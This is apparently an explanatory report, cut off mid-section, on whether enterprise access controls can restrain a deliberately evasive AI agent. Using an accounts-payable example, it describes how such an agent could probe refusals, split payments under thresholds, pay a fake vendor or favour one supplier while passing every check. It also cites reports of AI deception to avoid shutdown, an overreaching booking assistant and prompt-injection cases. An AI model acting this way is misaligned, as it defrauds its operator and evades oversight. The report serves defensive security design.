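# Enterprise Access Controls Against a Deliberately Evasive AI Agent

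## What enterprise access controls do, and which adversaries they assume

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. Companies have long used it to govern staff and software. For example, a clerk can log in to the invoice system but not the payroll system, a manager approves large payments, and a log records who did what. Many companies now run agents, which are programs built on an AI model that choose and carry out actions through tools such as email, databases and payment systems. They tend to govern these agents with their existing identities, permissions, approvals and logs.

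Those tools were developed mainly with human users in mind. The 2014 *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says an autonomous service can request access, but that the requester is usually assumed to be human. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend handling agents within existing security frameworks, but also warn that governance designed for humans does not always work for agents. How well existing controls suit agents depends largely on the threats the company expects. Access controls have mostly had to deal with employees who make mistakes and outsiders who break in. A deliberately evasive agent would instead pursue an end its operator does not want, and choose its actions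 so that the controls neither stop nor reveal it.

### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle accounts payable, the job of paying suppliers. The agent reads invoices, edits vendor records (names, addresses, bank details) and releases payments under $10,000. Larger payments need approval from a second agent. The accounts-payable agent can also call a reporting service, which compiles spending summaries and can read much more of the company's data than the agent can. The company logs every call.

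In security, a *principal* is anything to which a system grants or refuses access. The two agents, the reporting service and any human clerk are all principals. A *permission* allows one operation on one resource, such as releasing a payment. A principal's *authority* covers everything it can bring about with its permissions, directly or through other programs. The accounts-payable agent has no permission to read payroll data, but if the reporting service will include payroll figures in a summary for anyone who asks, obtaining those figures is within the agent's authority.

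*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, makes a similar distinction and adds two terms. A *grant* delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from a user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. In the accounts-payable case, the designated reviewer is itself an agent.

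### Following one payment

An AI agent reads a $4,200 invoice from a parts supplier, finds the supplier in the vendor records and sends the payment system a request to release the money.

The system first authenticates the agent by checking that the credential it presents belongs to the accounts-payable agent's account. This check establishes which account the request comes from, but not whether the payment is a good idea or what led the agent to request it.

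Authorization, the decision to permit or deny a request, comes next. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST design guide, divides this work among three components. A policy engine evaluates the request using the company's rules and any available information about the account and the machine, then logs its decision. A policy administrator issues a credential for the session and directs an enforcement point, which controls access to the payment system, to open the connection. The enforcement point monitors that connection and eventually closes it. The engine permits a payment of $4,200, but would require the second agent's approval before permitting one of $14,000.

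The payment system then executes the request, which has already passed the access check. If the connection times out, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, and a retry may pay the supplier twice. Revoking the agent's permission at that moment blocks the retry, as Zhou and Zhang point out, but it does not cancel a request the service has already accepted.

The log entry comes last and records the account, action, amount, time and outcome. NIST warns that accountability can be lost if a system grants access based on general characteristics and never ties each access to an identified requester. Even a complete entry records the call but not the reason for it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask, as an open question, how agents could log both their actions and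 their intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way. One difficulty is that the statement of intent would be written by the same agent whose conduct is being examined.

### Roles, attributes and least privilege

The simplest rule for the policy engine is a list in which the owner of a resource records which accounts may use it and how. Unless somebody removes old entries, users accumulate privileges over time.

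Role-based access control groups permissions into roles that match jobs. The company defines a "payments clerk" role once and assigns it to whoever does that work, person or program. This is easier to manage, but roles are coarse. If access should depend on several facts at once, administrators end up creating a new role for every combination, which NIST calls "role explosion".

Attribute-based access control (the ABAC of the handbook's title) replaces the job title with a test. The rule looks at characteristics of the requester, the resource and the circumstances, and combines them with ANDs and ORs. One for the accounts-payable agent might read:

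```
ALLOW release_payment IF
  requester.function = "accounts payable"
  AND payment.amount < 10000
  AND vendor.status = "approved"
  AND vendor.days_since_bank_change > 30
```

This rule is sensible and much more precise than a role. But the agent also edits vendor records. If that permission covers the status field, the agent can mark a vendor as approved, and it can change a bank account and wait a month. An attribute rule is only as trustworthy as the principals who can write the attributes, and here they include the agent that the rule is supposed to restrain.

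All of these schemes are based on least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs. This is feasible for conventional software because someone can read the code to determine what it needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, show why it is harder for agents. If a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project, the right policy lets it open that issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different policy. No developer wrote down these privileges in advance, because there was no fixed program to write them for.

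Zhou and Zhang apply least privilege earlier, when the agent chooses a plan. Let $G$ be the permissions in the current grant and $A(\pi)$ the permissions that a plan $\pi$ requires. Among plans good enough for the goal, the agent should look for one with $A(\pi) \subseteq G$, and it should ask for more permissions only if it finds none. Trimming permissions to fit a plan is not enough, because an intrusive plan may need every one of its permissions even when another way of doing the job needs only half of them. Since the agent usually chooses the plan, it partly controls the set of permissions that least privilege is meant to minimise.

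### Service accounts, tokens and expiry

A service account is an identity that belongs to a program. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that software agents may need less proof of identity than people do to log in, such as a single secret key instead of a password and a second factor. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes how attackers steal such keys when organisations leave them unchanged, protect them poorly or share them among several agents. If both agents in the accounts-payable case share one account, it also becomes impossible to tell from the log which of them released a payment, or to demonstrate that two separate parties approved it.

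An agent often acts for a particular person, in which case the company wants to give it some of that person's access without sharing the password. This is called delegation, and the common standard for it is OAuth. A server issues a token, a piece of signed data that names a scope such as "send mail" or "read calendar", and the agent presents the token to each service it calls. According to Booth and colleagues, OAuth is the main method for authorizing agents in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

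The trouble is in the scope. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The company's policy records that correctly. But the token says only "may send mail", so the mail service checks it, finds it genuine and would just as happily deliver the summary to Bob. Every component did its job and the limit still disappeared. They state the requirement that the system broke as

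$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq \mathrm{Allowed}(P)$$

where $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ the tokens and checks that implement it, $\mathcal{E}$ everything those checks would let through, and $\alpha$ a translation of those effects back into the policy's own terms. In words: whatever the machinery permits, the policy must permit too. A token that says "may release payments", with no amount and no vendor in it, fails this test unless the payment system checks both for itself.

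Delegation can also cause a limit to be exceeded. If an agent with permission to buy one item tells two helpers to buy one each, both helpers stay within the limit, but the company ends up with two items. Zhou and Zhang describe a fix in which a helper reserves the item in a shared record before buying it, with the check and the reservation happening as one indivisible step.

Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a stolen copy soon becomes useless. Expiry also forces the system to recheck whether access should be allowed. In one scenario from the six agencies' guidance, a support agent keeps relying on an "allow" decision cached at start-up, and an attacker who has compromised one of its components uses that decision to reach account-management functions. These measures help against theft but do less against an agent that misuses its own credential, because the agent is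 entitled to a new token when the old one expires.

### Zero trust

Older corporate networks had firewalls that were hard to get past, but anyone who did could reach most of the systems inside. Zero trust does not treat users or devices as trustworthy just because they are inside the network. Rose and colleagues trace the idea to work at the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum in 2004; John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester, later coined the name. The principles of zero trust include treating every request as if an attacker were already on the network, granting access per session with the least privilege the task needs, and considering behaviour as well as identity. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build versions of it from commercial products.

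Their illustration is an airport, where passengers clear security once and then wait near the gates, all trusted equally. Zero trust tries to shrink that waiting area by putting a checkpoint as close as possible to each resource worth protecting.

This is a real gain for the accounts-payable agent, because compromising it no longer opens the human-resources database. But the design has an acknowledged limit. An attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the company granted to that account. For example, a corrupt human-resources employee can still open the employee database. The remaining defence is to compare behaviour with past patterns and deny access when something looks unusual. That should catch a thief who behaves unlike the account's owner, but it is much less useful against an owner with bad intentions who has behaved the same way all along.

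### Four adversaries

How good any of this is depends on who is on the other side. Four cases are worth keeping apart. (For a program, "wants" means only the end that its choice of actions serves.)

| Adversary | What it knows | What it wants | What it does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Its task and some of the rules | What the operator wants | Stops, or asks |
| Outside attacker | What it can steal or find by probing | Money, data or disruption | Tries another account or another weakness |
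| Hijacked agent | The agent's inside view, plus an outsider's instructions | Whatever the outsider wants | Follows any fallback in the instructions, while the outsider may send better ones |
| Deliberately evasive agent | The rules, its own permissions and perhaps what the log captures | An end the operator does not want | Learns where the boundary is and looks for a permitted way round |

Refusals work well on honest mistakes. If the agent misreads $900 as $90,000, the system asks for approval and the error comes to light. *Overreach*, where an agent exceeds its intended scope to finish its assigned task but has no aim opposed to the operator's, is somewhat harder to handle. In a notice of 11 August, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report of an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant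 also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. It need not have been hostile to do any of this. But an overreaching agent may treat a refusal as another obstacle to finishing the task, so its next few steps can look much like evasion from outside. Several incidents in 2026 have raised the question of whether an agent was overreaching or evading controls.

Passwords, tokens and network checks work best against outside attackers, if only because defenders have had decades of practice. Rose and colleagues expect attackers who want money to go after accounts with access to payment systems. The accounts-payable agent has such an account. The six agencies describe a similar case, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges,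 alters contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, and the log looks legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action.

An outsider can hijack an agent without stealing anything. In an attack called prompt injection, he writes instructions, such as "update the supplier's bank details," into an invoice or other document the agent will read, and the agent acts on them with its own valid credentials. Christodorescu and colleagues present eleven attacks on agentic systems, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code, and stress that attackers could carry them out without sophisticated technical tools. Because the instructions have to come from outside the agent, defenders can filter inputs, track where text came from, or keep the agent that reads invoices separate from the one that pays them.

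When the agent itself is evasive, there is no malicious line in the invoice to find. The agent may know about the $10,000 threshold because its instructions mention it, or because a payment of $10,400 once returned an error message. Unlike a clumsy attacker, it has reason to avoid actions that would be blocked, since monitoring software looks for failed attempts. Whether such agents exist outside the laboratory is disputed. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance says that some AI systems have demonstrated a capacity for strategic deception, such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown, and that agents may behave differently under evaluation. These statements concern capability and don't establish how often deployed agents behave this way.

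### Planning for an untrusted insider

An operator can choose its controls without settling that dispute. It can adopt an *untrusted-insider* threat model, which means planning as if the agent might work against it, without claiming that the agent does. Banks make cashiers count the till in front of a colleague, and nobody takes this as an accusation. Zero trust already applies the same reasoning to networks, where designers assume an attacker is present, whether or not one is, because the assumption leads to better design.

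In the threat model for the accounts-payable agent, the agent holds every permission the company gave it, understands the rules at least as well as the people who wrote them, can spread a plan over hundreds of calls, and may behave impeccably while it expects scrutiny. It cannot do what the enforcement point actually refuses, as long as that check sits outside the model and the agent cannot tamper with it (specialists call such a check a reference monitor). Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing line of research that starts from these assumptions, treats the model as an untrusted or at best probabilistic component, and puts hard limits around it. Most of that work addresses prompt injection, but the limits apply wherever a bad request comes from, so they are a natural starting point for an evasive agent as well. Firms already apply some of this thinking to human insiders, with mixed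 results.

The assumption has drawbacks, because more approvals slow payments and narrower permissions sometimes prevent the agent from doing legitimate work. The six agencies would avoid much of this problem by using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company whose agent releases payments and edits bank details has presumably accepted more risk than that.

### What counts as adequate

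In this report, a control is "adequate" against a given harm and a given adversary if it prevents the harm, limits it to a size the company has decided it can bear, or reveals it in time to act.

In the accounts-payable case, the approval rule is a preventive control. The agent cannot send $50,000 in one payment unless the second agent agrees, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the second agent's independence.

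The $10,000 threshold caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments, so on its own it does not limit total losses. Twenty payments a day at $9,500 come to $190,000. A daily ceiling of $40,000 across all vendors would limit total daily losses, and it would apply equally to all four adversaries because it does not depend on anyone's motives. It would also delay some legitimate payments at the end of the quarter.

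Revealing the harm is a matter of timing. The company must notice and respond before the loss becomes irreversible:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

If a bank can recall a transfer only within a day and an accountant reads the log once a month, the accountant will see most transfers too late to recall them, even if the log is accurate. At $190,000 a day, losses reach $3.8 million in twenty working days. Faster review helps with that pattern, which any decent monitoring software should flag by the first afternoon. It helps less if the agent sets up one plausible vendor and pays it $3,100 a month for "equipment maintenance", because every log entry is then correct and a reviewer looking for refused requests or odd amounts will find neither.

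## The case that permissions enforced outside the model are enough

A payment system that refuses every unapproved payment above $10,000 will refuse a $14,000 request whether the agent misread an invoice or spent a month preparing a theft. People who would rely on permissions base their case on this fact. There is no dependable way yet to establish what a model's actions are meant to achieve, but on this view the operator only needs a list of actions that must not happen and a check outside the model that stops them.

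Let $F$ be the set of forbidden actions, and let $D(c, s)$ be the decision to permit or refuse action $c$ when the company's systems are in state $s$. This decision does not depend on the model's intent. So if every action has to pass through $D$, and $D$ refuses every action in $F$, then no forbidden action happens, regardless of which model requests it or why.

Other safeguards are presumably weaker against more capable agents. Training and testing give evidence about how a model usually behaves, but an evasive agent may behave well only during the test. A second model can review the agent's requests, but the agent may persuade it to approve them. A fixed limit of 10,000 enforced outside the model blocks a request for 14,000 however capable the agent is.

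### Hostile programs in the 1970s

The researchers who developed access control did consider hostile insiders, but the common complaint that such insiders were overlooked is roughly fair for the products most companies bought.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers that many people would share, from terminals in secure and unsecured areas, with classified and unclassified information on the same machine. Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent* quotes his name for the danger, the "malicious user threat": a user who looks for flaws in the design or the code and exploits them. Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between programs and resources and meets three requirements:

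- It checks every attempt to reach a resource.
- The programs it governs cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

If the accounts-payable agent can also reach the bank through an old file-transfer job that nobody connected to the policy engine, the $10,000 rule covers only one of its two routes to the bank. If the agent can edit the file that holds the rule, it can raise the threshold to $1 million. And if the checking software has millions of lines of code, nobody can be confident that it checks everything or resists tampering.

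David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the research contractor MITRE, soon gave the Air Force a mathematical model of what such a monitor should enforce. Every file and every running program carries a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. A program may read only at or below its own level. The less obvious rule concerns writing. If a program can read object $o_1$ and at the same time write to object $o_2$, then

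$$\mathrm{level}(o_1) \le \mathrm{level}(o_2)$$

Information can therefore move up but not down, so a program with a secret file open cannot write to an unclassified one. The rule is needed because an employer that trusts an officer with a secret clearance to keep secrets out of a public memo can't assume the same of the software she runs.

Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* gives the example of a programmer who hides a function, called a Trojan horse, in a word processor so that he can read his colleagues' private files. When a colleague runs the program, it has her permissions, so ordinary checks let it open her files and copy them to a place where he can read them. The Bell-LaPadula rule blocks the copy if that place has a lower security level than the files. The monitor doesn't have to detect the hidden function, and it would treat a program without one the same way.

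Much like that word processor, an AI agent that runs on an employee's credentials acts with her authority and may use it in ways she would not have chosen. Computer scientists were designing rules for this case half a century ago.

The protection had limits. It covered secrecy only, so a low-level program could still write upward and corrupt records that it was unable to read. It also depended on who could change the levels. If a system lowers every label to "unclassified" on request, nothing it does afterwards breaks either rule, because no secrets remain. (An accounts-payable agent that can mark vendors as approved has a similar power over an attribute rule.)

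These rules are "mandatory", meaning that neither users nor file owners can waive them, and most commercial systems did without them. The labels, whose structure *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes, came from the military and government, and a payroll office has no clearances to base them on. Companies also tend to worry about altered records at least as much as leaked ones. Ordinary business also keeps moving information downward. For example, the accounts-payable agent reads confidential bank details and then emails a payment notice to the supplier, which the rule on writing forbids. An administrator would have to exempt the agent, and after enough exemptions the rule protects very little. Most companies settled for permissions that owners and administrators grant at their discretion. These stop one user from opening another's files, but they don't stop a program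 already running under an authorized user's account.

Research on agents has since returned to using labels. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions FIDES, a system that attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to data and tracks them through the agent's work. Someone still has to label the data sources beforehand.

### Nadella's essay and Microsoft's products

On 10 October 2026 the chief executive of Microsoft made the modern case for controls outside the model. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, proposed that companies treat AI models as they treat insiders with access to important systems. ("Super intelligence" has become an official American term for AI in general. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use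 it.)

Nadella argues that engineers can trace the behaviour of conventional software to a particular path in the code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or weights. The company that deploys a model is still responsible for what the model does, whatever assurances the provider gives, so he writes that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." He does not claim that models are malicious, only that any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and that the design has to allow for this.

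He is also wary of using models to supervise models. He recommends the practice for testing, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model inside an opaque layer of software, watched by another opaque model. The controls on access and action must therefore sit outside the model, and he cites the 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. In practice this means separating the model from the harness, the software that runs it and passes on its tool calls. He lists seven principles:

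| Principle | What Nadella asks for |
|---|---|
| Model diversity | No single model is the only support for an important outcome, or checks its own work |
| Observe everything | Every meaningful action leaves tamper-proof evidence that people can read |
| Verifiability | Companies continuously test the whole system, including failures and attacks |
| Independent controls | The company itself can determine what a model may reach and do |
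| Independent auditability | No model controls both the system's behaviour and the evidence about that behaviour |
| Containment | The design assumes a compromised model, and an authorised person can stop it mid-task |
| Incident disclosure | Affected people learn of failures promptly, and the industry shares the lessons |

Of Nadella's seven principles, only independent controls and containment are strictly access controls. The other five concern evidence, testing, redundancy and disclosure, so he does not claim that permissions alone are enough. He also calls visibility into a model's written reasoning "non-negotiable", though he concedes that nobody knows how to make that reasoning reliably faithful. The view that permissions are enough relies almost entirely on one part of his architecture.

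Microsoft has announced a product for that part. As Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* describes it, Dynamic Permissions gives each agent its own identity and only the authority that an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it. Organisation-wide policies set an outer limit and prevent the agent from obtaining authority that its user lacks. In set notation (not Microsoft's), the intention is

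$$G_{\text{agent}} \subseteq G_{\text{task}} \cap G_{\text{user}} \cap G_{\text{organisation}}$$

where each $G$ is a set of permissions. The agent's share can shrink or expire when the task changes or ends, while the employee's own access stays as it was. Actions with a larger impact can require approval from a verified person.

For a task such as "pay this week's parts invoices", the system might give the accounts-payable agent permission to release payments to the relevant vendors until Friday, but not permission to edit vendor records. An agent that never holds both permissions at once would find it harder to change a vendor's bank account and then pay it. How much harder depends on how narrowly the system sets $G_{\text{task}}$, and on whether the agent can ask for a record-editing task and then, a month later, a payment task.

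Microsoft has an obvious commercial interest in all this. Its products for identifying, registering and restricting agents already support 60 types of local agent, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a chief executive who calls for controls outside the model is calling for something his company sells. That doesn't make the argument wrong. It is a reason to want test results, and Help Net Security reported none for Dynamic Permissions. (Microsoft also announced tools that tighten access when an agent's behaviour looks risky, among them AI supervisors called Guardian Agents. These depend on judging behaviour, which the pure permissions view tries to avoid.)

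### Progent: rules on tool calls

Progent, an academic design by Shi and colleagues, sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call. They chose to check tool calls because an agent affects the outside world only through them, and because each call has a fixed format of a tool name and arguments, which a program can check without interpreting prose. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the arguments, and either allows or forbids calls that meet them. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule.

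Writing such rules by hand for every request would be hopeless, so a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Since this puts a fallible component in charge of security, Progent adds a mechanical check on revisions. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A revised policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

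and any other revision needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, decides the question by looking for a call that $P'$ would allow and $P$ would not. No language model takes part in that step. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but never grow. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

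1. The initial policy allows one action, a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes three more tools. The solver classes this as an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy now narrows to allow Slack messages to that name only, and the change takes effect automatically.
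4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent obeys and tries to send the email. No rule allows it, so Progent blocks the call. If the planted text also fools the policy-writing model into proposing email permissions, the solver flags another expansion and the approver can refuse.
5. The agent posts the summary, which the policy allows.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Unless the table names another model, the agent ran on gpt-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long surpassed.

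| Test | No defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all revisions approved automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, initial policy never revised | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB, all revisions approved automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules brought the rate to zero.

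These are good results, but the headline figures measure something slightly different from the guarantee, because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion in those runs to imitate a careless user. The solver could classify a revision as dangerous but could not stop it, so the 1.0% mostly reflects how well gpt-4o wrote policies. Requiring a person to approve expansions looks practical, since they made up only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo, but it still depends on that person deciding correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that discusses Progent, similarly notes that the guarantees of hand-written rules depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when they write them.

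Shi and colleagues tested Progent only against outside attacks, assuming an honest user and an attacker who can plant text in emails or web pages but cannot alter the model. They did not test an agent pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's, so the measured rates are weak evidence of how well Progent would restrain one. Progent should still block such an agent's forbidden calls, because it treats the agent as a black box and bases each decision only on the tool call.

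Some details of Progent would need to change for use against an evasive agent, though. By default, Progent responds to a blocked call by giving the reason and inviting the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps an honest agent finish its job, but would also help an evasive one learn what the policy allows. An operator can have Progent stop the agent instead. The agent's latest call is also part of the policy-writing model's input when it determines whether to revise the policy, so an evasive agent would have some influence over the requests that reach the approver.

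### AC4A: permissions on resources

A rule about one calendar tool does not restrict a second tool, or a web page, that reaches the same calendar. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) therefore attaches permissions to the resource. Its assumptions are also closer to the case of a deliberately evasive agent, because it treats the agent as untrusted and perhaps malicious by design. It trusts the checking framework, the applications and whoever grants permissions. AC4A responds the same way whether the agent exceeds its permissions accidentally or maliciously.

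Each application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days. A permission pairs a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When an agent calls the application, AC4A takes the following steps:

1. It intercepts the call and passes the name and arguments to a *permission function*, which the application's developer has written. The function returns the permissions that the call requires.
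2. For each required action, AC4A takes the permissions the agent already holds and subtracts them, one by one, from what the call requires.
3. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A refuses it and shows the user which permissions are missing.

Suppose an agent may read only January's events but asks for all events from 1 January to 15 February. AC4A refuses the call because the agent's permission doesn't cover the 15 days in February. For agents that use a browser, AC4A applies the same permissions by hiding parts of the web page before the agent sees it.

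Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game with a private match history, and on a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent allowed to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user allowed that flight, and it could not read the user's credit card details without further permission.

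The demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real websites, but not how well it resists an adversary, because Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves. They also report no attack success rates, so there are no figures to compare with Progent's.

Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that AC4A cannot yet express some rules directly. To allow only purchases below $200, a developer would have to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource, and the accounts-payable agent's $10,000 limit would need the same workaround. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so if a user lets an agent change one meeting, the agent can later delete another on the same day. Sharma and Grossman describe access control as necessary but insufficient for security.

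### Where NIST's project stands

Companies that want an official design will have to wait. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues to find out whether existing identity standards could work for agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). According to the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a summary of the comments is on a new resource hub, and the centre will now review feedback on a rolling basis, with no deadline.

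NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* discusses problems drawn from those comments, most of them old. People give agents their own passwords. Developers give agents long-lived keys and leave the keys in configuration files. Agents get broad access, or run on an employee's computer under the employee's account. Companies ask people to approve so many requests that they start clicking "allow" without reading.

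The post names standards that exist or are under development for several of these problems. Rich Authorization Requests, for example, allow much finer limits than a traditional token scope such as "may release payments". But the post also warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit vulnerabilities, or find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

NIST followed this on 27 October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three co-authors. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Humans should be involved when the stakes are higher. Systems should separate an agent's permissions from its choices about what to attempt, and keep a tamper-evident log that the agent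 cannot change. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which is close to Nadella's position. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Demonstrations will come next, and eventually a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

### What the view must assume

The logical guarantee holds only if every action passes through the check. Progent's proxy mode requires no change to the agent's code, but it does not cover tools built into the agent. AC4A leaves parts of a web page visible if nobody has linked them to a resource. Zhou and Zhang describe lower-level systems that intercept a browser's network requests or confine the processes in which tools run. These systems can catch actions that tool-call checks miss, but somebody then has the difficult task of expressing a rule about approved suppliers in terms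 of raw requests.

The policy also has to be right. AC4A cannot independently verify a permission function. If a calendar's developer declares that a call needs access only to January when it also reads part of February, AC4A enforces the wrong requirement. Sharma and Grossman include an experimental mode, called YOLO, in which a language model supplies whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. They describe it as not secure at all, apart from the log it leaves. An approver who always clicks "allow" provides about as much protection.

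The system that enforces permissions must stay out of the agent's reach. This is harder when the agent's job is to maintain servers, since one of them may run the policy engine. Enforcement software also has flaws, like any other software. Anderson wanted the monitor to be small enough to analyse completely. Nadella's seven principles don't include this requirement. He relies instead on continuous testing, which can find flaws but cannot show that none remain.

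Finally, someone must be able to describe the harm in advance as a forbidden action, and this may be the most demanding assumption. A payment system can enforce "never pay more than $10,000 without approval", but it can't enforce "never pay for maintenance that nobody carried out" if it sees only the vendor, the amount and the date. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as steering an agent towards the attacker's own product among several valid options. An accounts-payable agent could do something similar without any attacker. If two approved suppliers have invoices due and there is cash for only one, it could pay the same supplier first every month, and every payment would pass the check.

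## The case that permissions limit damage but cannot judge how authority is used

The accounts-payable agent can favour one supplier month after month using only the permissions its job requires. People who hold a second view of access control regard this as typical. Paying suppliers, editing records and sending email all do harm when done for the wrong reason, so any agent useful enough to do these jobs has some authority that can do harm. A permission check compares the requested operation with a rule but does not test the purpose of the request, so it allows harmful uses that fall within the agent's permissions.

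People who hold this view accept that a check outside the model can block every action on a list. They doubt that a company can list every harmful action without also blocking the agent's legitimate work.

### One call for two invoices

Suppose two invoices arrive, each for $3,100 of equipment maintenance and each from an approved vendor. One contractor serviced the machines and the other never turned up. The agent pays either of them with the same kind of call:

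```
release_payment(vendor, amount = 3100, purpose = "equipment maintenance")
```

Let $D(c, s)$ again be the decision on call $c$ when the company's systems are in state $s$, and let $f(c, s)$ be the facts that the rule actually uses, such as the amount and the vendor's status. If the genuine payment (1) and the false one (2) match on those facts, the decisions must match too:

$$f(c_1, s_1) = f(c_2, s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; D(c_1, s_1) = D(c_2, s_2)$$

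The company can permit both payments or refuse both. If it refuses both, it no longer has an agent that pays for maintenance.

One remedy is to have the rule check more facts. Accountants have long done this with the three-way match, which releases a payment only if the invoice agrees with a purchase order and a record of delivery. It works well for a crate of parts that a warehouse worker has counted. It works less well for maintenance, where the delivery record may be one person's word that somebody came, and not at all if the agent can write that record itself. It also doesn't help when two invoices are genuine and the agent chooses which supplier to pay first. The effectiveness of permissions therefore depends partly on how much of a business's activity leaves evidence that the agent did not produce.

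### What access-control researchers concede

Designers of access controls mostly agree that permissions cannot judge how authority is used. Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient", mainly because somebody may leave out restrictions or set them wrongly. But they also concede that their system, AC4A, cannot ensure that an agent takes the correct action, only that its actions stay within its permissions. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting other events. AC4A blocks the deletion if the agent lacks write permission, but allows it if the user has granted that permission so that the agent can book the meeting.

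Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that an agent with permission to read a mailbox may use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. They are considering an outsider who manipulates what the agent reads, but an evasive agent could misuse the same permission without being manipulated.

Their survey also contains a theorem that limits the vetting of agents but not the enforcement of permissions, though they conclude from it that fixed permissions fail. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary program and to delete everything if that program ever finishes. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish (computer scientists call this the halting problem), so no general method can tell in advance whether such an agent will attempt the deletion. This rules out a universal test that certifies agents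 as safe beforehand. But an enforcement point doesn't need to predict the attempt, because it can refuse the deletion when the agent requests it.

### A comptroller who needed no extra access

Employers have always had this problem with people. The *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider threat as the potential for someone to use authorised access, or an understanding of the organisation, to harm it. Under that definition, someone who has logged in with valid credentials can still be a threat.

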